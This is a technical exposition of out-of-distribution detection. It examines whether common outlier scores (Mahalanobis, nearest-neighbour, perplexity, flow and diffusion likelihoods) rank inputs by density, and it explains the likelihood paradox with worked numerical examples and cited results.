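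AP-OOD involves a similar choice, between summing the scores of its heads and taking the smallest. Each head j has a score of −dⱼ² + log‖wⱼ‖², where dⱼ is the distance along that head and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of its weight vector. Hofmann and colleagues found that the sum separated OOD texts better than the minimum. The logarithmic terms do not affect the ranking by the sum, but they affect which head has the smallest score and therefore the ranking by the minimum.

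Sums of log-scores depend on scale. Multiplying the second model's log-score g₂ by 10 preserves that model's ranking but makes it dominate the sum. Strictly increasing transforms are therefore harmless only when applied to the combined score or to the score of a model used alone.

Conformal p-values avoid both problems because they depend only on how each model ranks held-out data. A detector can flag an input when the smaller of its two p-values is at most 0.025. Each p-value is that low for at most 2.5% of in-distribution inputs, so the combined false-alarm rate is at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets, even if the two scores are strongly related. But p-values do not recover the missing constants. If one model covers the distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another covers the distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1, readings of 2 and 10.2 each get a p-value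 of about 0.046 from their own model, even though the density at 10.2 is ten times the density at 2.

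## Which density do widely used outlier scores rank by?

Most widely used scores measure how far an input's feature vector z, computed by an encoder, lies from the training features. They do not estimate p(x) directly. Such a score ranks inputs by p(x) only if it ranks feature vectors by their density and that ranking matches the order of the inputs under p(x).

### Mahalanobis distance

Let μ be the mean of the training features and Σ their covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis score is

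s(z) = −(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The log-density of a normal distribution with this mean and covariance is s(z)/2 minus a constant, so the score ranks features by a normal density fitted to them. The ranking is also correct for non-normal features if their true density falls steadily as this distance grows, as it does for some heavy-tailed distributions. This condition fails when the features form separate clusters. For example, if half the features lie near −10 and half near 10, the score is highest at zero, where there are almost no data.

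For classifiers, the usual remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Morteza and Li point out that this score still does not rank inputs by density, because the density sums contributions from every class. In their example, two equally common normal classes have means 2 and −2 and variance 1. An input of 0 is two standard deviations from both means, and an input of 3.9 is 1.9 from the nearer one, so the score ranks 3.9 as more typical. But the density is higher at 0 (0.054) than at 3.9 (0.033), because both classes contribute at 0.

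Summing over the classes corrects the ranking, but it made almost no difference in Morteza and Li's tests. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the average AUROC over six out-of-distribution image datasets was 82.67% with the sum and 82.70% with the nearest class, probably because one class usually contributes nearly the whole sum when features have many dimensions. These results therefore can't be used to distinguish a score that matches the assumed density from one that only approximates it.

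Deep SVDD scores an input by the squared distance between its encoding and a fixed centre, so it ranks inputs by a normal density around that centre with the same variance in every direction. The ranking does not reflect any variation that the encoder lost in training.

The highest class probability, another common score, does not rank inputs by any density in the two-class example. It is 0.5 at a reading of 0 and approaches 1 as the reading moves away from 0 in either direction, so the region above any level between 0.5 and 1 is infinitely long. The energy score can fail in the same way.

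### Nearest-neighbour distance

The nearest-neighbour score is −r, where r is the distance from z to the k-th closest training feature. A ball of radius r around z reaches k of the n training features. In d dimensions its volume is V·r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Dividing the share of features in the ball by its volume gives a density estimate:

p̂(z) = (k/n)/(V·r^d) = k/(n·V·r^d).

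k, n, V and d are the same for every input, so p̂ falls as r grows, and −r ranks inputs exactly as p̂ does. This ranking matches the ranking by true feature density if the density is roughly constant within each ball and k is large enough for a stable count.

The estimate can be far too high away from the data and still give the right order. Suppose the features follow a standard normal distribution, the sample is large, and k is 5% of n:

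| z | r | Estimated density | True density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 4.36 | 0.0057 | 0.000000006 |

At 6, the ball has to reach back to the edge of the data, and the estimate is almost a million times too high. The estimate falls so slowly that the total area under it is infinite. But the region where it exceeds any given positive level is bounded, so some density ranks points in the same order.

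Small clusters cause errors that do affect the order. Suppose k is 50 and the training set contains 20 LaPerm photographs whose features almost coincide. To contain 50 training pictures, the ball around a new LaPerm photograph must include 30 of other cats, so r depends on how far away those are and hardly at all on how tightly the LaPerms cluster. A smaller k would help here but make the estimate noisier everywhere. High dimensions also make the order depend on small differences in distance. With 768 features, a common number for image encoders, increasing the distance by 1% lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 2,000.

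A smoother version uses all the distances. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, use a score equivalent to

s(z) = T·log Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖/T),

where the zᵢ are reference features and T controls how quickly their influence fades. They present the method as a shift away from density estimation, but the sum is a kernel density estimate with bandwidth T, apart from a constant factor. What differs is the data whose density it estimates. Each image is reduced to two numbers, the total squared size of a diffusion model's noise predictions and of the changes between them. The 80 to 150 reference images are also chosen to cover the data well, which tends to give sparse areas more than their share. The score therefore follows a flattened version of the density of those two numbers. Its average AUROC over 12 pairs of image collections was 93.7%.

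### What an encoder discards

An encoder can map different inputs to the same vector, and any score computed from that vector is then the same for all of them. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with sequences of two tokens. In real text a token is a word or part of a word, but here each token is a pair of numbers. Familiar sequences have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. Foreign sequences have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1).

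Averaging the token vectors is a common way to get a single vector for a text. Here the average is about (0, 0) for both kinds of sequence, so even the exact density of the averages cannot separate them. Yet each foreign token is 20 standard deviations from the nearest place where familiar tokens occur. In the full four-dimensional space, the density at a typical foreign sequence is about 10^174 times lower than at the centre of the familiar ones.

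AP-OOD separates the familiar and foreign sequences perfectly by replacing the average with attention pooling. A head trained only on familiar sequences learns a vector w near one of the familiar token positions, say (1, 1), and gives most weight to the token closest to w. In a familiar sequence, that token's dot product with w is about 2. Both foreign tokens have a dot product of about 0, so any weighted average of the two is also about 0.

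When an encoder maps several discrete inputs, such as texts, to the same output, the probability of that output is the sum of their probabilities, so it is at least as high as the probability of any one of them. Any text that produces a rare output must therefore be rare, though a rare text can also produce a common output. Hofmann and colleagues use this to argue that if the lowest head score is low enough, p(x) is below ε. They assume that the pooled values are normally distributed, and they treat the density of those values as a probability. Their argument also covers the lowest head score, whereas AP-OOD normally uses the sum. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that flagged texts are rare, not that accepted texts are common.

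A classifier needs only the information that distinguishes its own classes, so it can discard the rest. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on its three classes, but its training hadn't required features that distinguish cats from dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the AUROC was 0.537.

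### Lost features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues tested four larger classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to see how much of the problem lies in the features. They trained another classifier, the oracle, to separate in-distribution features from those of a foreign collection, then tested it on held-out features from both. A practical detector can't be trained this way because the foreign data are unknown in advance. The oracle still made errors on the harder collections. Even with features from a much larger encoder, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, its AUROC was below 95% on ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes outside the original 1,000.

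The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary. A curved boundary might separate foreign features that are surrounded by familiar ones, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method. The oracle is better read as a practical estimate of how much information the features retain.

Much of the remaining error came from directions in feature space that did not help detect the foreign images. Li and colleagues combined features from both groups, found the directions in which they varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions differed between foreign collections. For one encoder, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and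 photographs of plants and animals.

Irrelevant directions can weaken detection even when the normal density is exactly right. Suppose 768 features are independent and standard normal, and foreign inputs differ only by a shift of five standard deviations in one of them. The squared distance of an ordinary input averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The shift adds only 25 on average, so the AUROC is about 0.67. Keeping 32 features, including the shifted one, raises it to about 0.95, and keeping only the shifted one makes it almost 1. Each reduction improves detection of these inputs while moving the ranking further from that of the full feature density. However, inputs shifted only along a discarded feature become undetectable.

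### Scores on a news summariser

Hofmann and colleagues used the language model PEGASUS as the BBC news summariser and kept it fixed. They fitted each detector that needed training to vectors from 100,000 in-distribution examples, with no outliers. The out-of-distribution texts came from CNN and the Daily Mail, the 38 publications in the Newsroom collection, Reddit, and a set of chat dialogues. AP-OOD had about as many parameters as the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score. The results are averages over five data splits and training runs.

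They computed the scores separately from the encoder's vectors for the article (the input) and the decoder's vectors for the generated summary (the output). All figures are AUROCs in per cent:

| Score | Inputs, mean | Outputs, mean | Inputs, CNN/Daily Mail | Outputs, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.4 | 88.5 | 54.3 | 74.2 |
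| Deep SVDD | 91.6 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 66.6 |
| AP-OOD | 98.9 | 96.4 | 97.5 | 93.5 |
| Perplexity | – | 63.8 | – | 41.7 |

The nearest-neighbour score came last on inputs and second on outputs, so the choice of features changed which score worked better. AP-OOD's largest gain was on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are the hardest to tell from BBC news. The other methods that use these vectors first average the tokens. With equal attention to all tokens and as many heads as dimensions, AP-OOD's distance reduces to the Mahalanobis distance between averages, so its gain may come from information that averaging removes. The gain does not establish that AP-OOD ranks articles by p(x), which nobody knows for BBC articles.

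### Perplexity and the length of a text

Perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under the model, per token. Its logarithm is

−(1/L) Σ log p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁, x),

where x is the article, y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the summary, and L is their number. A detector treats high perplexity as a sign of an OOD input. But the formula contains only the probability of the summary given the article. An article from an unfamiliar source can have a very predictable summary, and an ordinary article can have many equally good ones.

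The AUROC of 41.7% on CNN and Daily Mail articles means that their summaries had lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles more often than not. Yet the FPR95 was 77.8%, better than the 92.2% for the Mahalanobis score on inputs. Evidently, a minority of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries had very high perplexity, while most had perplexity similar to or lower than that of the BBC summaries.

Perplexity was more competitive in English-to-French translation. Its mean AUROC over eight out-of-distribution datasets was 72.3%, compared with 71.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 74.4% for the nearest-neighbour score on outputs. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. A sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries, so a low probability is less likely to arise merely because there are many good outputs.

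Dividing by L prevents long texts from scoring low merely because their probabilities have more factors. But it applies a different transform to each length, so it need not preserve the ranking by probability, and can even reverse it. Suppose a model writes the word "a" with probability 0.9 at each step and stops with probability 0.1:

| Number of "a"s before stopping | Probability of the text | Average probability per token |
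|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| 99 | 0.000003 | 0.88 |

The average here is the geometric mean, counting the stop symbol as a token. It rises with every extra "a", although the text becomes less probable. No probability distribution can rank texts this way, because infinitely many texts have an average above 0.8, and each would need a probability above the same positive number, so their probabilities would sum to more than 1.

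The average log-probability also varies more among short texts than among long ones. Suppose the log-probabilities of tokens in ordinary texts are independent, with mean −2 and standard deviation 2, and a detector flags texts whose average is below −3. It flags about 6% of ten-token texts but almost no hundred-token texts, so its false alarms fall mainly on short texts. Averaged token vectors have a similar problem, since they also vary more among short texts.

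### Density models in pretrained feature spaces

One can also train a flexible density model on the features instead of assuming that their density is normal. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data step by step. They estimated a feature vector's log-density by following the learned process from the vector back to noise and adding up how much the process expands or contracts volume along the way. The score ranks images by feature density to the extent that the diffusion model has learned that density.

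With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data, the choice of encoder affected AUROC much more than the choice of score. Mean AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets was 63.8% with the MAE encoder, 87.2% with DINO and 93.2% with DINOv2. For each encoder, the diffusion model and two simpler scores were within about three percentage points of each other. In a medical test with healthy tissue as in-distribution data and tumours as outliers, the diffusion score reached 89.4% with an encoder trained on tissue images and 61.3% with one trained on everyday photographs.

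A more flexible density model did not always detect more outliers. With features from a vision transformer, its AUROC was 95.2%, against 92.5% for the nearest-neighbour score. With features from five other image classifiers, the nearest-neighbour score was better each time. Ding and colleagues suggest that the larger number of features in some of these classifiers may require a more powerful model.

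They also trained diffusion models of varying quality on DINOv2 features and found that models with a higher average log-likelihood detected outliers better. Li and colleagues found the opposite for normal mixtures fitted to features from another encoder. A better fit to the feature density can therefore help or hurt detection, depending on the features, the model and the outliers.

### Measuring the ranking directly

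Artificial data with a known density allows a direct test of whether a score preserves the density ranking. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, ran this test on ICED, a network that takes a table of data and returns an unnormalised log-density for each new row. They trained it once on artificial tables, and it needs no refitting for a new table. Its training loss penalises errors in the log-density where the density is high, as well as pairs of rows that it ranks in the wrong order.

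Their measure, pairwise ordering accuracy, is the share of all pairs that a score puts in the same order as the true density, with tied scores counted as half. Guessing gives 50%. With four rows there are six pairs, so reversing one pair gives 83%. Marszałek and colleagues also tested detection on ADBench, a suite of tables with labelled anomalies, giving each method only ordinary rows as a reference. The table shows ordering accuracy on three kinds of artificial data and mean AUROC on ADBench, all in per cent:

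| Method | Normal mixtures | Heavy-tailed mixtures | Warped mixtures | ADBench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICED | 78.2 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| Fitted normal mixture | 77.3 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| Kernel density estimate | 73.6 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 82.3 |
| TabEBM | 58.9 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 52.9 |

TabEBM derives its energies from a classifier trained for another purpose. ICED had an advantage on the artificial data because its training tables came from the same kind of generator, but it still put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. When the pairwise term was removed from its loss, its accuracy on normal mixtures fell only to 77.2%.

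These four methods come in the same order on ADBench as on the first two kinds of artificial data, which suggests that better density rankings may help detection. But ADBench contains real tables with unknown densities, so the comparison cannot show that any method ranks their rows correctly by density. ICED came third among 26 methods on ADBench. TACTIC-C, one of the two methods ahead of it, was trained to output anomaly probabilities and does not estimate a density.

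A score can order only about three-quarters of pairs correctly and still reach an AUROC of 88.3%, because ordering accuracy covers all pairs, including those of two very ordinary rows, whereas AUROC compares only in-distribution rows with outliers. For example, capping the standard normal density at 0.2 barely changes its AUROC against uniform outliers, but it cuts the ordering accuracy on in-distribution readings to about 71%, because most readings then tie at 0.2.

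A score can also rank in-distribution points correctly but detect outliers poorly. For data with density 2x between 0 and 1, the score s(x) = x orders every in-distribution pair correctly, but its AUROC against outliers uniform between 0 and 10 is about 0.07. Some of Marszałek and colleagues' tests partly address this problem by altering a few values in the test rows, which moves the rows slightly away from the data. ICED's accuracy in those tests was 72% to 74%.

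### When a better benchmark result changes the ranking

A change that improves a score on one benchmark can move it away from the ranking that works on another. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested moving each feature vector towards the known classes before scoring it. Their starting score places a bump around each of a selected set of training features, adds the bumps within each class, and takes the highest class total. If the bumps all have the same width and weight, this ranks inputs by the largest of several kernel density estimates, one per class. The method then moves the vector and keeps the highest score along its path.

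The movement can't lower any input's score, but it can still make the ranking worse. If an in-distribution input's score rises from 5 to 6 and an out-of-distribution input's score rises from 4 to 7, a correctly ranked pair becomes wrongly ranked. When there are no ties, the change in AUROC equals the share of pairs that the movement corrects minus the share that it spoils. Wang and Xiao chose a movement rule that raised AUROC from 71.8% to 72.9% on held-out ImageNet-1K data. The same rule lowered AUROC by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. It spoiled more pairs than it corrected in all nine runs on these three datasets.

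Simplifying the density estimate had a much larger effect. On ImageNet-1K validation data, the starting score had an AUROC of 73.2% when the bump widths differed between classes and 87.1% when they were the same. Replacing the separate bumps with one average direction per class raised the AUROC to 90.2%, although a single direction describes each class's density less fully.

Wang and Xiao prove that any deterministic change to an outlier score lowers AUROC for some choice of in-distribution and outlier distributions if it reverses the order of two inputs with different scores or ties them. Their proof puts all the in-distribution data at one of the two inputs and all the outliers at the other. When the in-distribution data are fixed, every score has an AUROC of 0.5 on outliers from that same distribution, so a change that makes outliers easier to detect in one populated part of the space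 must make them harder to detect in another.

AUROC directly tests the density ranking when the outliers are uniform over a bounded space. Benchmark outliers, however, are usually photographs or texts from a few other collections and occupy a tiny part of the input space. On these benchmarks, a high AUROC shows that a score ranks most of the outliers below most in-distribution inputs. A score that is 1 for every in-distribution example and 0 for every outlier would get a perfect AUROC without ranking any two in-distribution inputs by density.

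## Why can a density model rank foreign inputs above familiar ones?

A distance or an energy score can fail because it is a poor stand-in for the density. That explanation doesn't apply to models that estimate p(x) itself, yet the ones that *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested in 2018 often gave foreign images a higher density than familiar ones. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox, because they usually call the density that a model assigns to an input its "likelihood".

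### Higher density for house numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Glow, a normalising flow that turns images into vectors of noise, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared CIFAR-10 test images with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. They reported bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, this means the average log-density of the house numbers was about 2,300 nats higher.

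The whole histogram for house numbers lay towards higher densities than the one for CIFAR-10, the training set, so a few odd images do not explain the higher average. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for this pair. Glow models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, also gave higher density to the handwritten digits of MNIST (1.833 bits for MNIST against 2.958 for FashionMNIST, where fewer bits mean higher density). Neither stopping the training early nor averaging five models helped. The result also held for PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and for a variational autoencoder. However, a Glow trained on house numbers gave lower density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

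The problem also appeared in other models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained another flow, RealNVP, on ImageNet and found that it gave higher densities to celebrity portraits and house numbers than to ImageNet images. Li and colleagues scored images by a large diffusion model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the log-density. The score failed badly on photographs of textures but did reasonably well on plants and animals.

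### A wrong estimate or a high true density

These results have two possible causes. The model may give high density to house numbers where the true density is low, an error that better estimation would fix. Or the true density may be high at inputs that people would call foreign, in which case better estimation would not help.

A high true density at foreign inputs sounds contradictory, but it is easy to produce in many dimensions. Take 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates. The log-density is

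log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 − 500·log 2π.

For a random sample x from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, ‖x‖² averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. At the origin it is zero, so the log-density there is about 500 nats higher than at a typical sample. The log-densities of the samples have a standard deviation of only about 22 nats. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a normal distribution centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never resemble it.

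Samples from a 1000-dimensional standard Gaussian stay away from the origin because so little volume lies near it. A typical sample is about 31.6 units away. Halving that distance multiplies the density by e^375, or about 10^163, but divides the volume of the ball within that distance by 2^1000, or about 10^301. The chance that a sample comes within half the typical distance is below 10^(−138).

Suppose the foreign inputs come from a normal distribution with the same centre and half the standard deviation. Their ‖x‖² averages 250, so their log-density under p exceeds that of typical samples by about 375 nats. A detector that used the exact density would rank nearly every foreign input above every familiar one, giving an AUROC of almost 0.

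At α = 0.05, the density level set is still the smallest region that contains 95% of the probability. It is a ball of radius 32.8, and the foreign inputs lie deep inside it. A hollow shell that leaves out 2.5% of the familiar samples on the inside and 2.5% on the outside would reject nearly all the foreign inputs, but its volume is about 950 times the ball's. Removing the middle saves almost no volume, and the outer edge has to move outwards to make up for the lost probability. The density ranking is optimal if outliers are evenly spread, but such outliers would almost never land near the centre.

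### What flows learn from pictures

Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs, so no experiment can directly settle which cause applies to the house numbers, but there is good evidence that model error plays a large part. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that estimation error caused the observed failures, rather than a mismatch between high density and high probability. Kirichenko and colleagues traced how such an error can arise inside a flow.

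RealNVP and Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves part of the image, a, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, b:

b → (b + t(a))·exp(s(a)).

Neural networks compute the shift t and the scale s. The log-density includes the sum of the s values, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies what remains after the shift, and large outputs have low density under the standard normal noise distribution. A large scale therefore raises the density only if −t(a) is close to b, which means that the network predicts b well from a.

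In nearly any picture, a pixel's value can be predicted well from its neighbours. In a simplified flow that predicts each pixel value once and scales the error to unit size, halving the prediction error adds one bit per dimension to the log-likelihood. The gap between CIFAR-10 and the house-number images is close to that, at 1.075 bits per dimension, and many of the house-number images have large, smooth areas that are easy to predict.

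Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious way for a flow to predict accurately. They trained one on images of clothing, with layers that alternately transformed the top and bottom halves of each image. Its later layers reproduced halves of handwritten digits almost perfectly, although the flow had never seen a digit. An earlier layer had encoded one half of the image in the other and the next layer decoded it, a process that works on digits as well as on clothing.

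When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks that compute s and t, flows trained on clothing became better at detecting digits. This is evidence of model error, because the true density of the clothing pictures does not depend on the network fitted to them. If two flows rank digits and clothing in opposite orders, at least one is wrong. The flows could also separate two image collections when trained explicitly to do so. Ordinary training does little to encourage this separation, since a tiny share of misplaced probability can create a very high density away from the training data while barely lowering the average log-likelihood.

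*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* points to an earlier explanation, the spread of the pixel values. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, but SVHN varies less around its average in all three colour channels. For a version of Glow whose transformation changes volume by the same factor everywhere, a second-order approximation predicts higher density for SVHN whatever the parameter values. In a test of this idea, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density the model assigned to both collections. SVHN's smaller spread resembles the example of a narrow normal distribution inside a wider one. However, the approximation describes the model near a single point and does not establish that the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is high at SVHN's images of house numbers.

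### Entropy and image complexity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-density into two parts. Let q be the distribution of the foreign inputs and p̂ the model. Then

average of log p̂(x) over q = −KL(q‖p̂) − H(q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p̂), measures how badly the model fits the foreign inputs and is never negative. The entropy H(q) measures how spread out they are. Inputs with low entropy can therefore have a high average density even if the model fits them poorly.

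In the 1,000-dimensional example, the narrow distribution is very different from the wide one, with a divergence of 318 nats. But its entropy is 693 nats lower, so the average log-density of the foreign inputs is 693 − 318 = 375 nats higher than that of the familiar ones.

Low entropy alone does not reverse the ranking. The entropy difference must exceed the divergence of the foreign data from the model, apart from a correction for the model's misfit to its own training distribution. If house numbers practically never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, SVHN diverges enormously from the true distribution, and a perfect model would rank house numbers low despite their low entropy. The formula is an identity that holds for any model, so explaining the reversal also requires a reason why SVHN's divergence from the trained model is so small, and the coupling layers provide one.

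Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, but a detector has to score individual images. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used the complexity of each image instead. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they averaged random noise over blocks of pixels and enlarged the result to the original size. The simpler images this produced tended to have higher density.

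Their correction compresses each image with a general-purpose compressor and adds the compressed size L(x) to the log-density, both in bits per dimension:

s(x) = (log₂ p̂(x))/d + L(x).

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has a code length of 3.464 bits under the model and compresses to 5, while a house number has a code length of 2.389 and compresses to 3. Subtracting code length from compressed size gives scores of 1.54 and 0.61, which is the desired order. If the house number compressed only to 4 bits, its score would be 1.61 and the order would be wrong again. The correction works when the two images differ more in compressed size than in code length. Serrà and colleagues found that it performed about as well as existing detectors or better. However, it needs a compressor suited to the type of data, and Bomatter and colleagues point out that some fields have none.

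Complexity also affects diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found a strong effect on the parts of the density bound computed at low noise levels, where fine detail still matters, and proposed a similar correction.

### High density with little probability

A trained flow never generates house numbers, even though it gives them such high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains this with local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which inputs can vary around a point. If inputs vary in only a few directions, their probability lies on something like a thin sheet. Because the sheet is so thin, it can hold almost no probability even when the density on it is very high.

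Suppose ordinary photographs vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions. One image in a million is taken with the lens cap on, and these images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in the other 90. At the centre of the lens-cap group, the narrower spread multiplies the density by 100^90, or 10^180, and rarity divides it by a million, so the density there is about 10^174 times the highest density of ordinary photographs. Yet a sample of a thousand images would probably contain no lens-cap shots.

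The paper's detector therefore uses two thresholds. It flags an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but its estimated intrinsic dimension is low. This clearly outperformed density alone. Different estimators of intrinsic dimension gave very different values for the same images, but this may have mattered little because detection depends only on the order of the estimates. For flows, the estimate requires a full matrix of derivatives, which Bomatter and colleagues consider too much computation for the most flexible modern flows.

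The geometry explains how inputs in a thin region can have high density and still have a near-zero chance of being generated. This explanation applies whether the true distribution has such regions, as in the lens-cap example, or a model creates them by mistake.

### Typicality tests

If familiar inputs lie in a shell, a detector can look for the shell. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging inputs whose log-density is unusually high as well as those for which it is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, their test computes

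|average of −log p̂(x) over the batch − H|,

where H is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training data. It flags the whole batch when the difference exceeds a threshold set by resampling held-out familiar data. Inputs that pass are close to the distribution's typical set, the set of inputs whose log-density is near its average. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a single narrow-distribution sample is enough, because it lies about 17 standard deviations from the expected value.

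Real images needed larger batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It did worse on other pairs:

| Model and training data | Foreign data | Batch size | Share of batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 150 | about 20% |
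| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 25 | 1% |

PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of densities, so the test could not separate them. The same happened with Glow trained on celebrity portraits and tested on CIFAR-10. Relying on batches also limits the test because, as Kirichenko and colleagues note, inputs in most applications do not arrive in groups that are all familiar or all foreign.

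Typicality also depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues compare two properties of a high-dimensional standard normal sample: its distance from the origin and the average of its coordinates. The origin is highly atypical by distance but perfectly typical by average. In 1,000 dimensions, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 has exactly the expected log-density, so the typicality test accepts it, even though its average is about 32 standard deviations from zero. Under a uniform density, every point inside the region has the same log-density, so the test can never reject any of them, as Le Lan and Dinh observe. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) restates a proof by Zhang and colleagues that, under mild conditions, any single score has some foreign distributions it cannot detect.

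### When a better fit detects worse

Li and colleagues found that detection can get worse as a model fits the familiar data better, which suggests that model error is not the whole problem. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions, one per class, to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. Detection of images from new classes improved steadily even as the fit to familiar data worsened. They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity portraits and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The worst-fitting flows detected poorly, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the fit improved.

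Their simplest example has one dimension. Familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), and foreign inputs follow N(2, 1). The model is a normal density with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The best fit is μ = 0, which is the true density, but detection improves as μ moves left, away from the foreign inputs:

| Model mean μ | Loss of average log-likelihood | AUROC, foreign inputs around 2 | AUROC, foreign inputs around −2 |
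|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 nats | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| towards −∞ | unlimited | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The last column, which is not part of the original example, shows that moving μ to −1 makes the detector useless against foreign inputs on the other side. A worse density estimate can be a better detector when its errors happen to help separate foreign inputs from familiar ones, but a developer cannot choose those errors in advance without knowing where the foreign inputs lie.

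Li and colleagues also added noise to the texture images that their diffusion model had failed to detect as foreign, then let the model remove it. The model often restored the textures accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. As with the coupling layers, what the model learned in training also works on foreign images, so they score as familiar.

### Corrections proposed in 2026

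Kim and Yoon reason from the entropy formula that if foreign images have high density because they are too simple, adding random noise should lower their density. They added noise only to images of house numbers, then scored these images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or celebrity portraits. The AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01.

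In practice, images don't come labeled as familiar or foreign, so Kim and Yoon compare each image's features, taken from a separate pretrained network, with stored features of the training images. They add more noise to images whose closest match is less similar, and the flow then scores the noisy image. Across ten pairs of image collections, this gave familiar images a higher average density than foreign ones.

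In one of their own tests, they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, and detection was about as good. The flow's only information about the image was then the strength of the noise, which depends only on the image's similarity to the nearest training example. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a nearest-neighbour score in the pretrained features rather than from the flow.

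Bomatter and colleagues keep the flow but ignore the density. A perfect flow would turn each familiar image into 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their method uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to test whether the numbers as a group have that distribution, and the unevenness of their frequency spectrum to detect correlations between them. It ranks each result against those from held-out familiar images and uses the more unusual of the two.

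The method needs no batches, because a single image supplies thousands of numbers. It would catch the point whose coordinates all equal 1, which the typicality test accepts. Kirichenko and colleagues had already seen that outlines of foreign images remain visible in a flow's noise, and such outlines are a form of correlation. In tests between CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity portraits, the method consistently beat plain density, the typicality test and a detector that combines three density statistics. It can still miss foreign images whose noise departs from the standard normal in ways other than correlation.

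Bomatter and colleagues also warn that resizing images can distort such comparisons. They cite an earlier diffusion-based detector that separated CIFAR-10 from celebrity portraits with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger images instead.

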